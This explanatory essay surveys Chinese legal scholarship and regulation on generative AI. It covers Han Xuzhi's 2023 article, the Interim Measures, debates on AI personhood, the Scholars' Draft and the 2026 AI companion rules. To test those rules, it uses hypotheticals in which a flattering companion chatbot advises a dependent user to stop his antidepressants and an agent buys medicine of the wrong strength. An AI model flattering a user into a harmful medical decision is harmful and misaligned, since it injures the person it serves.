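# Han Xuzhi on governing generative AI through the human–machine relationship

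## Who is Han Xuzhi, and what debate did the 2023 article enter?

Han Xuzhi (韩旭至) is a Chinese legal scholar at East China University of Political Science and Law in Shanghai. In 2023 he published an article in the journal 行政法学研究 (Administrative Law Review) on regulating generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images, audio, video or similar content. The article is titled 《生成式人工智能治理的逻辑更新与路径优化——以人机关系为视角》, roughly "Updating the Logic and Improving the Path of Generative AI Governance, from the Perspective of the Human–Machine Relationship".

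In the article's title, "governance logic" (治理逻辑) means a regulatory system's assumptions about what it regulates, whom it addresses and when it intervenes. "Human–machine relationship" (人机关系) means who directs, who relies on whom, and who answers for the result when people use AI systems. Han asks how the governance of systems like ChatGPT should change when it is viewed through that relationship.

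*Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) lists Han as an associate professor. Known as the Scholars' Draft, it is an unofficial proposal for a national AI statute, and Han was one of its seven drafters. The other six were five academics from other universities and an engineer from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute. The Digital Rule of Law Institute at Han's university released the proposal on its WeChat account on 16 March 2024, at most about fifteen months after his article.

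### The rules of 2023

The American company OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. It passed 100 million active users within two months, according to *通用人工智能视野下著作权法的逻辑回归* (2023), a copyright article by a Fudan University lecturer. China had no statute on generative AI at the time. In *生成式人工智能视域下的人权*, a study of generative AI and human rights, Fu Shuju (付姝菊, 2023) found the relevant law scattered across the Civil Code, the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law.

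On 11 April 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, published draft measures for comment. Lin, writing for the legal website China Justice Observer, judged that the draft set a relatively high standard for companies. Lin expected this to help the technology develop healthily, but noted that the cost of compliance might be a concern.

The regulator and six other government bodies issued the final text in July as the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect on 15 August. In *Providing China's Solution to Generative AI Governance*, an article in the newspaper Science and Technology Daily, Gong (2023) gave fraud as an example of the risks that prompted the rules and reported that CNN had called them a "major step".

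Article 22 of the Interim Measures defines generative AI technology as models and related technologies that can generate content such as text, images, audio and video. The test is what a model can produce. How autonomous it is makes no difference. Most duties fall on the provider, the person or organisation that offers the service to users. Under the Interim Measures, providers must:

- take responsibility for generated content as producers of online information, and sign a service agreement with users (Article 9)
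- use training data from lawful sources, respect intellectual property, and obtain consent for personal information where the law requires it (Article 7)
- state whom the service is for and what it is for, and guide users towards an informed and lawful use of it (Article 10)
- protect what users type in and the records of their use (Article 11)
- label generated images and video (Article 12)
- on finding unlawful content, stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, correct the model and report to the authorities (Article 14)
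- run a complaints channel (Article 15)
- undergo a security assessment and file their algorithms with the regulator, if the service can influence public opinion or mobilise the public (Article 17).

Several of these duties were heavier in April.

| Matter | April draft | Interim Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Research and in-house use | No express exemption | Exempt if the organisation offers no service to the public in mainland China |
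| Training data | Provider must be able to guarantee that data are true, accurate, objective and diverse | Provider must take effective measures to improve these qualities |
| Generated content | Must be true and accurate | Provider must take effective measures to improve accuracy and reliability |
| Security assessment | Before any service to the public | Only for services that can influence opinion or mobilise the public |
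| Unlawful output | Retraining or similar steps within three months to prevent a repeat | Prompt correction, with no fixed period |
| Users' identity | Provider must require real identity information | No such clause |
| Fines | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan where no other law sets a penalty | No fines of their own; other laws still apply |
| Over-reliance and addiction | Provider must guard against them in all users | Provider must guard against them in minors |

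The changes to training data and generated content matter a good deal in practice. A language model composes likely text and will sometimes get facts wrong, so no provider could have promised that everything it generated was true, but a provider can meet a duty to take effective measures. The change to over-reliance is less obviously technical. The July clause no longer covers adults who come to depend on a chatbot for medical or financial advice, as the April clause did, although the general duty to guide users still applies to them.

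Some scholars thought the Interim Measures were already behind the technology. Qin Ruibiao (秦瑞标, 2024), in *大模型时代生成式人工智能治理的逻辑更新与回应路径*, whose title is easy to confuse with Han's, identified risk grading, platform responsibility and algorithmic transparency as the core of the Measures, and argued that all three come from an earlier period of AI. Large models have general abilities, including some that emerge only at scale, and one company may now supply a model on which many others build applications, which makes it harder to say which of them is the platform. Zhang and Zhang, in *Logic and Pathways of Content Governance of Generative AI*, describe a more basic split between scholars who see no new risks in generative AI and want lenient regulation, and those who want new methods of governance.

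Han's article appeared in 2023, the same year as both the draft and the final text of the Interim Measures, and the year alone does not show which version he was working from. If one of his proposals resembles the Interim Measures, it could have influenced them, been a comment on them or resembled them by coincidence.

### Tool, independent subject or limited personality

The Interim Measures impose duties on people and organisations, not on AI systems. But Chinese scholars had argued in law journals for years about legal personhood for AI, or whether an AI system could itself hold rights and bear duties. In May 2023, Fu, a doctoral student at Beijing Normal University, sorted their answers into three positions.

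The tool position treats generative AI as a thing that people use. Its supporters hold that only human beings create knowledge, and that ChatGPT is a product of human intellectual labour on a larger scale. Fu reports their comparison of a painter's brush with a camera, in which the instrument changes but a person still makes the picture. The comparison is imperfect, because science can explain how a camera works but often cannot explain how a model reached its answer. Supporters also hold that an AI system has no consciousness or standpoint, no basis for holding rights and no need to exercise them. Fu cites Li Aijun's 2019 article for a variant in which whatever the system does counts as a legal act of its designers, makers or users, because it cannot act of its own accord.

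Supporters of independent status regard AI as a subject in its own right, alongside human beings. Fu cites the scholar Wang Tian'en, who pairs silicon-based AI with carbon-based humans. The main legal argument is based on originality. ChatGPT can return a stored fact, 1954, when asked when the first constitution of the People's Republic appeared. But when asked what that constitution meant for the rule of law in China, it composes an answer, and supporters regard this as the original thought that makes a person. They also compare AI to a company, which the law already treats as a person, and argue that an independent AI could bear responsibility for conduct that no human can explain or control. Some of the evidence is weak. Fu reports the argument that ChatGPT has expressed a wish to become human, but a model trained on human writing can produce such a statement without having the wish.

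Fu prefers limited personality. She cites Yang Qingwang and Zhang Lei, who wrote in 2018 on a fictional legal personality for AI, for the idea that the law should stop assuming that whatever is not a person must be a thing. An AI system would have some legal standing, with restrictions modelled on the guardianship of minors. It could not hold rights that depend on a human body, such as the rights to life and health, and it would have no duties arising from age, sex or kinship.

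Suppose a clinic's chatbot tells a patient to take the wrong dose of a medicine, and the patient falls ill. If the chatbot is a tool, the patient claims against the clinic, the developer or both. If it is an independent subject, the patient claims against the chatbot, which needs its own money to pay. If it has limited personality, the claim still concerns the chatbot's own conduct, but a guardian, presumably the clinic or the developer, is responsible for it.

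Shi Guanbin (石冠彬, 2019), in *人工智能民事主体资格论*, had proposed that an AI system could pay its debts from a compulsory insurance fund, as a company pays its debts from registered capital. Shi found no barrier in legal doctrine to making AI a civil subject, and rejected the objection that it would degrade human beings. But Shi also saw no urgency, because existing law could still solve the problems that AI had raised. In Shi's view, the choice would ultimately depend on whether personhood served human interests. This argument is more modest than the one based on consciousness or originality, and stronger, because it does not depend on what happens inside the machine.

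The guardianship model would not by itself change who pays in the clinic example. Under Article 1188 of China's Civil Code, a guardian is liable for harm that a ward causes, but compensation comes first from the ward's own property, if there is any. If the chatbot has no property, the clinic or the developer would have to pay, as under the tool position. Limited personality would change this only if someone also gave the system assets, which would require something like Shi's fund.

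Fu's objections to the other two positions also create problems for her own. Against the tool position, she argues that generative AI is a "strong" AI whose thinking in some respects matches that of a person with limited legal capacity, and that calling it a tool makes responsibility harder to assign. Against independent status, she argues that people stand behind every company and express their will through it, whereas a model is an algorithm. She adds that ChatGPT has no moral sense and cannot judge the risks it would be responsible for, and that its originality is doubtful because its output comes from human knowledge. But giving ChatGPT only limited legal personality would not make it able to judge those risks.

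Later in the same article, Fu warns that even a limited personality could weaken the standing of human beings if it brought AI rights such as reputation, inheritance or intellectual property. For example, she expects that if the law gave copyrights and patents to ChatGPT itself, companies would use them to strengthen their hold on the market. She supports some legal standing for AI but fears several of the rights that could come with it, and the article does not fully reconcile the two positions.

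Some scholars thought the whole discussion had gone wrong. In *人工智能法学研究的反智化批判* (2019), Liu Yanhong (刘艳红), a professor at Southeast University, described a surge of writing on AI in criminal law from 2017, after the government issued its development plan for a new generation of AI. Liu argued that much of this writing combined "AI" and "law" arbitrarily and produced false problems. In Liu's view, AI had not challenged the basic doctrines of law, and the only challenge was how to apply existing knowledge in new settings. Liu also argued that legal scholars should stop revering AI agents.

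Liu wrote three years before ChatGPT, so the criticism could not consider a system that can converse on almost any subject. It is still relevant to the clinic case, where ordinary liability rules identify someone who must pay, without anyone having to decide whether the chatbot thinks. The rules may identify the wrong person, and the patient may find it hard to prove what went wrong, but giving the chatbot personhood would not obviously help with either problem.

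The debate continued after 2023. *确立人工智能法律主体地位的再思考*, published in 2024, called for AI to have independent legal status because generative AI was moving towards general AI. Yet it would treat AI agents as persons with limited civil capacity and place them under guardianship, which is close to what Fu calls limited personality. In *生成式人工智能主体资质的本体论辨析*, Li, Bai and Xiong (李, 白 and 熊, 2025) rejected personhood altogether. They objected that both sides had mostly weighed practical needs without asking what makes something a subject, and concluded that only human beings have the dignity of persons and can bear moral and legal responsibility.

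### Trust in the machine

Other work from the spring of 2023 dealt more directly with how people use these systems. In *ChatGPT的法律风险与治理路径*, published in the same journal issue as Fu's article, Tan Zuocai (谭佐财, 2023), then at Wuhan University, traced the legal risks of ChatGPT partly to excessive trust in algorithms. Tan also blamed a data-centred approach and the law's slow response to technology.

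Tan's answer was a principle of limited trust, alongside respect for human dignity. Designers and developers would be mainly responsible for compliance. To keep ChatGPT from blurring the boundary of trust between people and machines, Tan proposed disclosure duties that vary with the user's expertise. A doctor and a patient who asked a chatbot the same question might therefore receive different warnings.

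## What does the article argue, and what does it propose?

A search, which was not exhaustive, did not find the text of Han's article, an abstract or another scholar's report of its contents. It is therefore unclear what Han thinks ChatGPT changed, which governance logic he finds inadequate and what he proposes instead. None of the arguments below should be read as his.

It is unclear from the title whether Han regards AI as a tool or a subject. People have relationships with their tools as well as with each other, so the title is compatible with all three positions on legal status. For example, in their study of human–machine trust, *人机“信任”何以可能？*, Wang Liang (王亮) and Liu Yufei (刘昱菲) develop a theory of the human–machine relationship while holding that AI systems are not moral subjects.

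Work by other Chinese scholars makes it possible to test the premise by asking which duties in a law based on the human–machine relationship would follow from that relationship, and which any regulator of a risky product would have imposed anyway.

### Which duties depend on the relationship?

*论生成式人工智能的法律风险与治理路径*, an article on the legal risks of generative AI, places two of the main risks, infringement of personal information and of copyright, in the training stage. If a company copies a novelist's books without permission to train a model, any infringement takes place before anyone uses the model, and lawmakers can prohibit it without a theory of how people and machines relate.

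The article identifies four more risks when the model generates content: false information, bias, loss of control as new abilities emerge, and misuse of algorithms in human–machine interaction. This is an ordinary list of risks, and only the last is expressly about the human–machine relationship. The remedies don't especially focus on that relationship either. For training, the article proposes widening the fair use of copyrighted and personal data found in public data. For content, it proposes continuing feedback and evaluation, and borrowing from "constitutional AI", a method of training a model to critique and revise its own answers against written principles.

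False information is a less clear case, because the harm depends partly on whether the user believes it. A doctor can often recognise a wrong dose and a patient often can't, which supports Tan's proposal to vary disclosure with the user's expertise. But product safety law could arrive at the same rule without a theory of the human–machine relationship. Drug companies already write one set of information for doctors and a plainer one for patients.

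Wang and Liu's analysis is harder to reduce to product safety. They argue that what people call trust in AI is really functional reliance, where people depend on a system because they expect it to perform well. They say this reliance easily turns into a false sense of security, because users can't see how the system reaches its answers and they project feelings onto it. Since the system can't bear moral responsibility and many people and companies contribute to what it does, there may be no one clearly responsible for the result, which Wang and Liu call a responsibility gap.

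The false sense of security matters even when a system is very good. Suppose a medical chatbot gives the wrong dose in one answer out of 50, and patients check every answer against the leaflet in the box, which catches 19 errors out of 20. One answer in 1,000 then leads to a patient taking the wrong dose. If the developer improves the chatbot until it is wrong only once in 500 answers, and patients stop checking, one answer in 500 leads to a wrong dose, which is twice the earlier rate even though the chatbot makes a tenth as many errors.

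A regulator who tested only the chatbot would record a large improvement and miss the problem that testing patients using it would reveal. A rule based on reliance could require the provider to run trials with the people who will use the service, before release and again once they have grown used to it, and to report the results to the regulator. This would still be risk regulation, and a careful safety regulator might ask for the same trials without mentioning the human–machine relationship, but the premise makes them harder to overlook.

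Wang and Liu's own answer is "meaningful human control", which has two parts. "Tracking" means that the system's behaviour responds to human values and moral reasons. "Tracing" means that responsibility for the behaviour can be clearly traced back to people. Tracing resembles what liability law already tries to achieve. Tracking is more demanding, because a system could comply with every content rule and still fail to respond to its user's reasons. It is also much harder to enforce, because an inspector can check whether a provider has labelled a video but has no comparably simple way to check whether a system responds to moral reasons.

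### From chatbots to agents

A person normally decides whether to act on a chatbot's answer. A patient, for example, reads the advice and decides whether to take the medicine. Warnings and limited trust both depend on that decision.

AI agents can remove it. Agents available in 2026 can browse the web, send email and buy things through a user's accounts. Suppose the patient tells an agent to reorder a medicine, and it buys tablets of twice the usual strength. The agent chose the product and paid for it from the patient's account, but the pharmacy may think the patient chose it. A general warning at sign-up that AI can make mistakes would have done little to prevent the error.

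Under a relational approach, one can still ask who directs, who relies on whom and who answers for the result, but the answers have to cover a series of actions. For tracking, the agent would need to recognise that "reorder" means the same strength as before, and to stop if that strength is out of stock. For tracing, the provider could keep a record of what the patient asked for, what the agent did and which company's system took each step. The provider could also require the patient to approve each payment, which would restore the moment of decision, but only if the patient reads the requests. Someone who approves 20 purchases a day without looking has the same false sense of security as the patient who stopped checking doses.

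In *人工智能时代网络空间的本体重构与治理转型*, an article on the global governance of cyberspace, Cai Cuihong (蔡翠红) describes a more fundamental break. Cai argues that action online used to begin with input from outside the system, but AI systems increasingly generate it themselves. Existing rules depend on authorities being able to identify who acted, attribute the conduct to them and predict how the rules will apply. When agents act across borders and no person clearly directs the key steps, Cai argues, responsibility shifts between models, computing power, data and platforms. Cai proposes "generative governance", in which many participants shape in advance the mechanisms that produce actions, instead of regulating the actions afterwards.

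This diagnosis is too strong for the pharmacy case. The patient, the agent's provider and the pharmacy are all identifiable, and the difficulty is how to divide the loss among them. The diagnosis fits better where agents from several companies deal with one another and no user has asked for the result. It isn't obvious there which human–machine relationship a regulator should examine, since much of the interaction is between machines.

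*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) states that Chinese regulators had recognised agents as a problem but had not yet written specific rules for them. China's AI Safety Governance Framework, revised in September 2025, names agents among the risks to be governed.

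## How do the proposals compare with Chinese rules and with the law Han helped to draft?

Since the content of Han's 2023 proposals is unknown, the closest evidence of his views on regulation comes from two 2024 works: the Scholars' Draft, which he co-wrote, and a short piece on the scope of AI law, published under his name alone.

### The Scholars' Draft

The Scholars' Draft of March 2024 has 96 articles in nine chapters. The chapters cover general principles, promoting the industry, users' rights, the duties of developers and providers, government supervision, special uses such as medicine and driverless cars, international cooperation, liability, and definitions and exclusions. The draft applies to all kinds of AI, whereas the Interim Measures cover only generative services. Zhang and colleagues do not identify who wrote which article, so no article can be attributed to Han specifically.

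Several articles deal with who directs an AI system. Article 9 requires developers and providers to assess and explain safety risks and to set up human supervision. Under Article 35, people whose interests an AI system may significantly affect can ask the provider for an explanation, reject a decision that AI made alone, and have it made again with a person taking part. Government bodies, courts and doctors may use an AI decision only as a reference (Articles 69, 70 and 72), and employers may not dismiss or punish workers on the basis of AI alone (Article 37).

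These rights help a bank customer when an algorithm refuses their loan application. They do less for someone using a chatbot, because the chatbot gives advice and the user makes the decision, so there is no AI decision to reject.

The articles on information are more useful to that person. Providers must explain a product's limits, risks and possible effects on users' rights (Article 33), and guide users towards safe and rational use (Article 46). If a service involves important personal interests, the provider must also offer help and training (Article 39). The clause against inducing addiction protects only minors, as in the Interim Measures.

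Developers and providers must assess security risks before they offer a product, repeat the assessment after any significant change, and keep the report for at least three years (Article 42). They must also report major incidents. Heavier duties apply to "critical AI", which Article 50 defines as:

- AI used in critical information infrastructure
- AI with a significant impact on personal interests such as life, freedom and dignity
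- foundation models, meaning general models on which others build, above a certain level of computing power, parameters and use
- other cases specified in laws and administrative regulations.

The article gives no figures for the foundation models. Developers and providers of critical AI must set up a dedicated security body, publish the responsible person's contact details, assess risks at least once a year and disclose them to users. They must also design the product so users can supervise it effectively (Article 55).

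In the 2024 essay panel *人工智能法：必要性与可行性* ("The AI Law: Necessity and Feasibility"), by Yang Jianjun, Zhang Linghan and colleagues, Zhang explains that the separate tier for critical AI is meant to lighten the burden on everyone else. The tier also affects the burden of proof in court. Under Article 85, an ordinary provider must pay for harm if it failed to meet its duties under the law, while a provider of critical AI must pay unless it can prove that it was not at fault.

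Another drafter on the panel, Cheng Ying, argues that existing rules put too much liability on service providers, who often have little control over the model they use. But Article 90 of the Scholars' Draft moves little of that liability to the model's supplier. Whoever builds on a foundation model is liable for violations, and the supplier shares liability only if it knew or should have known of the illegal activity and did not act. Suppliers of open-source models are exempt from that shared liability.

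### What Han wrote in 2024

Six of the seven drafters contributed to the panel, which appeared in May 2024. Han, by then also deputy director of the institute that had released the Scholars' Draft, wrote about which activities an AI law should cover.

Han wants the law to cover AI development, provision and use, unlike the EU's AI Act, which applies when a system is put on the market or into service. He thinks that condition belongs to product liability and should not limit the regulation of innovation. The law would also apply to activities abroad that could affect China's security or public interest, or the rights of people and organisations in China.

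He also writes that the Interim Measures cover only services because the Cyberspace Administration has a limited remit, and that a national law should cover products too, such as driverless cars and surgical robots.

Han worries that the usual definition of AI, the simulation of intelligent human behaviour by computer, would include many ordinary automated systems. He would therefore add a purpose, either specialised or general, and a list of uses: prediction, recommendation, decision-making and content generation. The Scholars' Draft defines AI in almost the same way. It isn't clear that these additions narrow the usual definition much, because every purpose is either specialised or general, and many simple automated systems make decisions.

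Han proposes four exclusions:

- **Scientific research.** Otherwise, university laboratories would have to carry out risk assessments and meet data-quality duties.
- **Free and open-source release.** People who publish a model openly have little control over what others do with it.
- **Personal and family use.** The Civil Code already governs it.
- **Military use.** The armed forces could not report to a civilian regulator, and need separate rules.

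The research exclusion can be hard to apply in advance. Han would regulate development that aims at a product, but he also writes that development is regulated if the product or service eventually reaches outsiders. A laboratory may build a model purely for research and license it to a company two years later. During development, it could not have known that the later license would make its work subject to regulation.

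The four exclusions match Article 95 of the Scholars' Draft. Han's piece came out about two months after the draft, so it shows that he supported the exclusions but not that he wrote Article 95.

It is impossible to tell whether the piece continues, narrows or departs from the 2023 article, because Han mentions neither that article nor the human–machine relationship, and the scope of a statute is a different question. Two of his remarks are loosely related, however. He writes that law can regulate only human conduct and not technology itself, which fits most easily with treating AI as a tool, although he does not discuss legal personhood. He also writes that an AI law should concentrate on relationships in which digital capabilities are unequal. He says this to explain why the law should exclude private use, so he probably means the relationship between a company and its customers.

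### A general law still in preparation

China had not enacted a general AI law by early November 2026. In June 2023 the State Council, China's cabinet, had planned to submit a draft to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the national legislature. Three years later the work was less advanced than that plan implied. Legal Daily (2026) reported in *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置* that the State Council's plan for 2026 called for faster work on comprehensive legislation for the "healthy development" of AI. The legislature's plan, published the same day in May, left the relevant bodies to research and draft the legislation, with deliberation to follow if circumstances allowed.

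The National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, promised in July to speed up the AI law, according to ITHome's *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026). After the agency held another press conference in November, Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reported that work on a basic, comprehensive law would accelerate, but that China still had no national statute dedicated to AI. When the Standing Committee closed its session two days later, the new laws listed in Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) included one on Antarctic activities and a revised Water Law, but none on AI. The legislators did ratify an agreement to establish a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization.

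Some of the delay is deliberate. Zhi Zhenfeng, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, told Legal Daily that China makes rules for particular fields first and will write a unified law when conditions are ripe. He argued that AI's uses differ so much between industries that a general law written too early could amount to vague principles. *AI立法地方探路* (2026), an article in the state news magazine 瞭望, also describes local AI rules as trials for later safety regulation.

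### The rules on AI companions

China's rules for anthropomorphic interaction services are the clearest recent example of rules for one field. These services imitate human personality and communication to engage users emotionally. The Cyberspace Administration of China (2025) published a draft on 27 December 2025 and took comments until 25 January. The regulator and four other government bodies issued the final rules on 10 April 2026, which took effect on 15 July. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) notes that the rules supplement the Interim Measures, so a companion service must comply with both.

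The final rules apply to services that offer the public continuing emotional interaction, such as care or companionship. Customer service, work assistants and educational tools are outside them unless they involve such interaction. According to the full text in City-Yuwa's Japanese translation (2026), providers must:

- tell users that they are dealing with AI and not a person, and repeat this prominently, for example in a pop-up, when a user shows signs of excessive dependence (Article 18)
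- remind users to watch the time after every two hours of continuous use (Article 18)
- not aim to replace users' social contact, control their psychology or make them dependent (Article 10)
- not flatter or indulge users to the point of inducing dependence and damaging their real relationships (Article 8)
- stop promptly when a user asks to leave, without prolonging the conversation (Article 19)
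- respond to extreme emotion with calming content and encouragement to seek help (Article 13)
- intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact if a user clearly faces a grave danger to life or health, such as suicide, or a major financial loss (Article 13).

The December draft went further in some respects, expressly requiring providers to assess users' emotions and degree of dependence. Its duty not to obstruct users who wanted to leave applied only to "emotional companionship services", a term that Carnegie Endowment (2026) pointed out was left undefined. The final text extends that duty to every service under the rules. It also replaces the express duty to assess emotions with a requirement that providers identify safety risks to users and be able to warn them about excessive dependence. Providers will still have to look for signs of dependence, but they have more freedom in how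 they do so.

A larger change is that the final rules no longer require a human employee to take over the conversation when a user explicitly proposes suicide or self-harm, as the draft did. The provider must intervene and contact someone close to the user, but the chatbot may keep talking. This makes the service much cheaper to run, since the provider does not need staff ready to take over at any hour, but it means that a chatbot may handle the most dangerous conversations.

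Other changes made the rules stricter. The draft required emergency contacts only from minors and older people, but the final rules require providers to collect a guardian's or emergency contact's details from users generally. They also ban virtual partners and virtual relatives for minors, and add fines.

Xin Yanyan (辛艳艳), a researcher at Fudan University, compares the Chinese draft with laws in New York and California in *价值嵌入与程序防御* (2026). In Xin's account, the American laws treat AI as a neutral tool, let users decide what kind of relationship they want with it, and intervene only in extreme cases such as suicide. The Chinese draft assumes that users are vulnerable in these relationships and also considers how the relationships affect users' ties with others.

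These rules therefore regulate the human–machine relationship more directly than the other texts compared here, but they have no documented link to Han's article.

### Eight months with a companion chatbot

Suppose a 34-year-old man lives alone and takes antidepressants. He has talked to a companion chatbot for an hour and a half every evening for the past eight months. One evening he mentions that the tablets make him tired. The chatbot, which has agreed with him about most things since the spring, replies that he sounds much stronger now and could stop taking them. He stops at once, becomes seriously ill and goes to hospital. The company that runs the chatbot has 300,000 monthly users.

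| Stage | Interim Measures | Scholars' Draft, if enacted | Anthropomorphic rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before launch | Security assessment only if the service can influence opinion or mobilise the public | Risk assessment, including effects on individuals | Safety assessment, repeated at 100,000 monthly users |
| At sign-up | State the service's intended users and purpose | Explain its limits, risks and possible effects | Disclose that it is AI and collect an emergency contact |
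| During the eight months | Guide him towards informed use; the duty on over-reliance covers only minors | Guide him towards safe and rational use; the duty on addiction covers only minors | Avoid inducing dependence and warn him if signs appear |
| When he mentions the tablets | Have effective measures to improve accuracy | Have measures to prevent false and harmful content | Avoid manipulating him into unreasonable decisions; intervene if his life or health is clearly in grave danger |
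| After the harm | Handle his complaint; other laws decide compensation | Compensate him if the company breached its duties, or, for critical AI, unless it proves it was not at fault | Possible fine of up to 200,000 yuan if a breach caused the harm; no compensation rule |

The anthropomorphic rules deal most closely with what went wrong, but this man's case might not meet any of their specific triggers. He spends about 360 hours with the chatbot over about 240 evenings, but he never sees the two-hour reminder because no single conversation lasts that long. His message about being tired expresses no extreme emotion or intention to harm himself, so the company may have no reason to call his emergency contact. If the company does notice his dependence, it must remind him that the replies come from AI, which he already knows. A warning to speak to his doctor before changing his medicine would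 be more useful.

The ban on excessive flattery is a better basis for action. A regulator could examine whether the company trained the chatbot to agree with users because agreement kept them talking. The compulsory safety assessment could help too, since it must cover how long people use the service and how the provider identifies users in extreme situations. But its listed topics do not expressly include the risk in this case, which is that people may follow the chatbot's advice more readily after months of use.

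Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, object that the rules identify vulnerable groups by too simple a standard. The special protections are for minors and older people. Dong and Wang would consider mental condition as well, which could extend the protections to this man. They also propose separate duties for direct and indirect providers, which would matter if the company had rented its model from another firm.

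Under the Scholars' Draft, much would depend on whether a companion chatbot counts as critical AI. The man's lawyer would argue that the chatbot has a significant impact on life and health, and the company would reply that it sells conversation. If the lawyer won this argument, the company would have to prove that it was not at fault. If not, the man would have to prove that the company had failed in a duty, perhaps by not explaining the risks of relying on the chatbot for medical advice.

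The Scholars' Draft could make a user's dependence on an AI companion harder to detect. Article 34 prohibits providers from using AI to analyse a person's habits or health without consent or another legal ground, so a company would need one of these to monitor a user for signs of dependence. The user might well refuse consent, and people who are already dependent may be especially reluctant to agree to monitoring that could lead the company to interrupt them.

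It is unknown what Han's 2023 proposals would add. The proposals in his 2024 piece would add duties for the firm that developed the model, if it was building a product, because he wants the law to cover the whole chain. The law would not cover the man's own use, which is a private matter, but it would still cover the company's service.

Suppose he instead downloads a free, open-source model and runs the companion chatbot on his own computer. Under Han's exclusions, like those in the Scholars' Draft, the AI law would not apply to his private use or to the model's release. No one would owe him a warning under that law, even if he depended on the chatbot just as much and received the same advice about his tablets.

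## How have other Chinese legal scholars used or disputed it?

A search for Han's name and the article's title found no work that cites the article and no reply by Han to a critic. Citations may still exist, because the search did not cover complete reference lists for most of the literature. The article is missing from the reference lists of Zhang Yan and Zhang Cicheng's 2025 article on content governance and Cheng and Gong's *A Logical Inquiry into Artificial Intelligence Governance on the Path of Humanism* (2026), which discusses human–machine relationships, but two lists are very little evidence of how widely other scholars have read Han. It remains unknown whether anyone has adopted, extended or criticised his argument.

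Several scholars proposed other ways to govern generative AI around the same time. They disagree mainly about what the law should regulate. Since Han's proposals are unknown, these frameworks can only be compared with the general idea of starting from the human–machine relationship.

Suppose a technology company trains a general language model. A medical software firm adapts it to answer questions about medicines, and a pharmacy chain puts the adapted version in its app. A customer who takes warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, asks whether she can also take ibuprofen for a sore knee. The app tells her that she can, but the combination can cause serious bleeding, and she ends up in hospital.

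### Regulating the model

Zhang Linghan (张凌寒, 2023), who later worked with Han on the Scholars' Draft, proposes making the model itself a new object of regulation in *生成式人工智能的法律定位与分层治理*. Zhang starts from the three roles in China's existing framework: technical supporter, service provider and content producer. On a video site these are fairly easy to tell apart, because one company rents out the servers, another runs the site and users make the videos. In the pharmacy case, the technology company supplied the technology, but its model also helped compose the answer, so the company looks like both a technical supporter and a content producer.

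She argues that the generative AI industry has different layers, and that each needs its own rules.

| Layer | Company in the example | Zhang Linghan's approach |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Technology company | Treat the model as digital infrastructure, with rules that favour development |
| Specialised model | Medical software firm | Classify and grade models, with safe harbours that protect firms from liability under certain conditions |
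| Service application | Pharmacy chain | Adapt the rules quickly and tolerate reasonable errors |

She considers base models infrastructure because any industry can build on them and they supply both content for people and synthetic data for other machines.

An advantage of the layers is that the law can give each company a duty it can carry out. The medical firm can test the model on several thousand known drug combinations before selling it. The pharmacy chain probably can't retrain the model, but it can switch off the feature the same afternoon.

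The approach could also leave the customer without compensation if the medical firm met the conditions of its safe harbour, the law tolerated the pharmacy's error as reasonable, and the technology company had few duties. Much would depend on whether that tolerance ruled out only fines or also claims for damages.

The customer is not part of any layer. The layers are positions in a supply chain, and a company's position does not depend on whether people check its product's output. A regulator could address unchecked reliance at the service layer, for example by requiring the pharmacy chain to find out how many customers act on the app's advice without asking a pharmacist. Layered governance therefore allows regulators to consider the human–machine relationship but does not require them to.

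Zhang Linghan's later work on a national AI law puts more emphasis on people. In *中国需要一部怎样的《人工智能法》？* (2024), she argues that the law should aim to promote development and that its institutions should reflect humanism. She proposes a statute of general provisions, with a regulatory system that suits China's current stage of development and that lawmakers would improve gradually. Such a law could survive changes in technology better than a detailed one. But the pharmacy chain would learn little from it about when its app may answer a question, a problem similar to the vagueness that worries Zhi Zhenfeng.

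### Changing how regulators work

Zhang Linghan's article appeared in the journal 现代法学 (Modern Law Science) in July 2023. The previous issue carried *生成式人工智能的算法治理挑战与治理型监管* by Zhang Xin (张欣, 2023). Zhang Xin identifies transparency, fairness and accountability as the core of algorithm regulation, and argues that large language models strain all three because they are large, easy to extend and have many uses.

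A wide range of uses makes fairness, for example, harder to assess. If an algorithm approves loans, a regulator can compare the approval rates of two groups of applicants, but a model that answers questions about medicines, homework and tax has no single outcome to compare.

Zhang Xin also compares three national approaches. The European Union bases its approach on risk, China on the type of actor and the United States on the application. All three date from a time when most AI systems were specialised, and Zhang Xin considers none of them a good fit for models with general abilities.

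The pharmacy case gives some support to this view. The risk of the base model depends on what other companies build with it, so a regulator would struggle to grade that risk in advance. An actor-based approach has to sort three companies into overlapping roles. Regulators who look only at applications could correct the pharmacy's app, but they would have to find the same error 200 more times if 200 other apps had inherited it from the base model.

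Zhang Xin's alternative is "governance-oriented regulation" (治理型监管). Regulators would open their powers to collaboration, combine different methods and make their measures consistent. For example, the medicines regulator and the internet regulator could share reports of harm and agree on one correction for the base model. This is mainly a proposal about how regulators should work, so they could follow it whether the law started from the model, the company or the user's reliance.

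Zhang Xin's criticism of risk-based regulation now looks too strong. Zhang wrote before the EU adopted its AI Act, which includes separate duties for providers of general-purpose models. A risk-based system can therefore cover such models, although predicting every use is still difficult.

### Qin Ruibiao and the similar title

Qin's 2024 article has much the same title as Han's, and its conclusion echoes Han's title even more closely by calling for updating the logic of governance and improving its path. This similarity is weak evidence of influence because "logic" (逻辑) and "path" (路径) are common in Chinese legal titles, including several others on generative AI. There is no other evidence that Qin drew on Han, and their stated perspectives differ: Han's is the human–machine relationship, and Qin's is the Interim Measures.

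Like Zhang Xin, Qin considers China's rules dated. But Zhang Xin describes the Chinese approach as based on actors, while Qin identifies three core parts in the Interim Measures, only one of which is platform responsibility.

Qin's remedies would keep the existing framework and repair each part:

- **Risk grading.** Layered and agile governance would help where a general model is hard to grade or a fixed grade becomes outdated.
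- **Platform responsibility.** The law would give duties to more of the companies in the supply chain.
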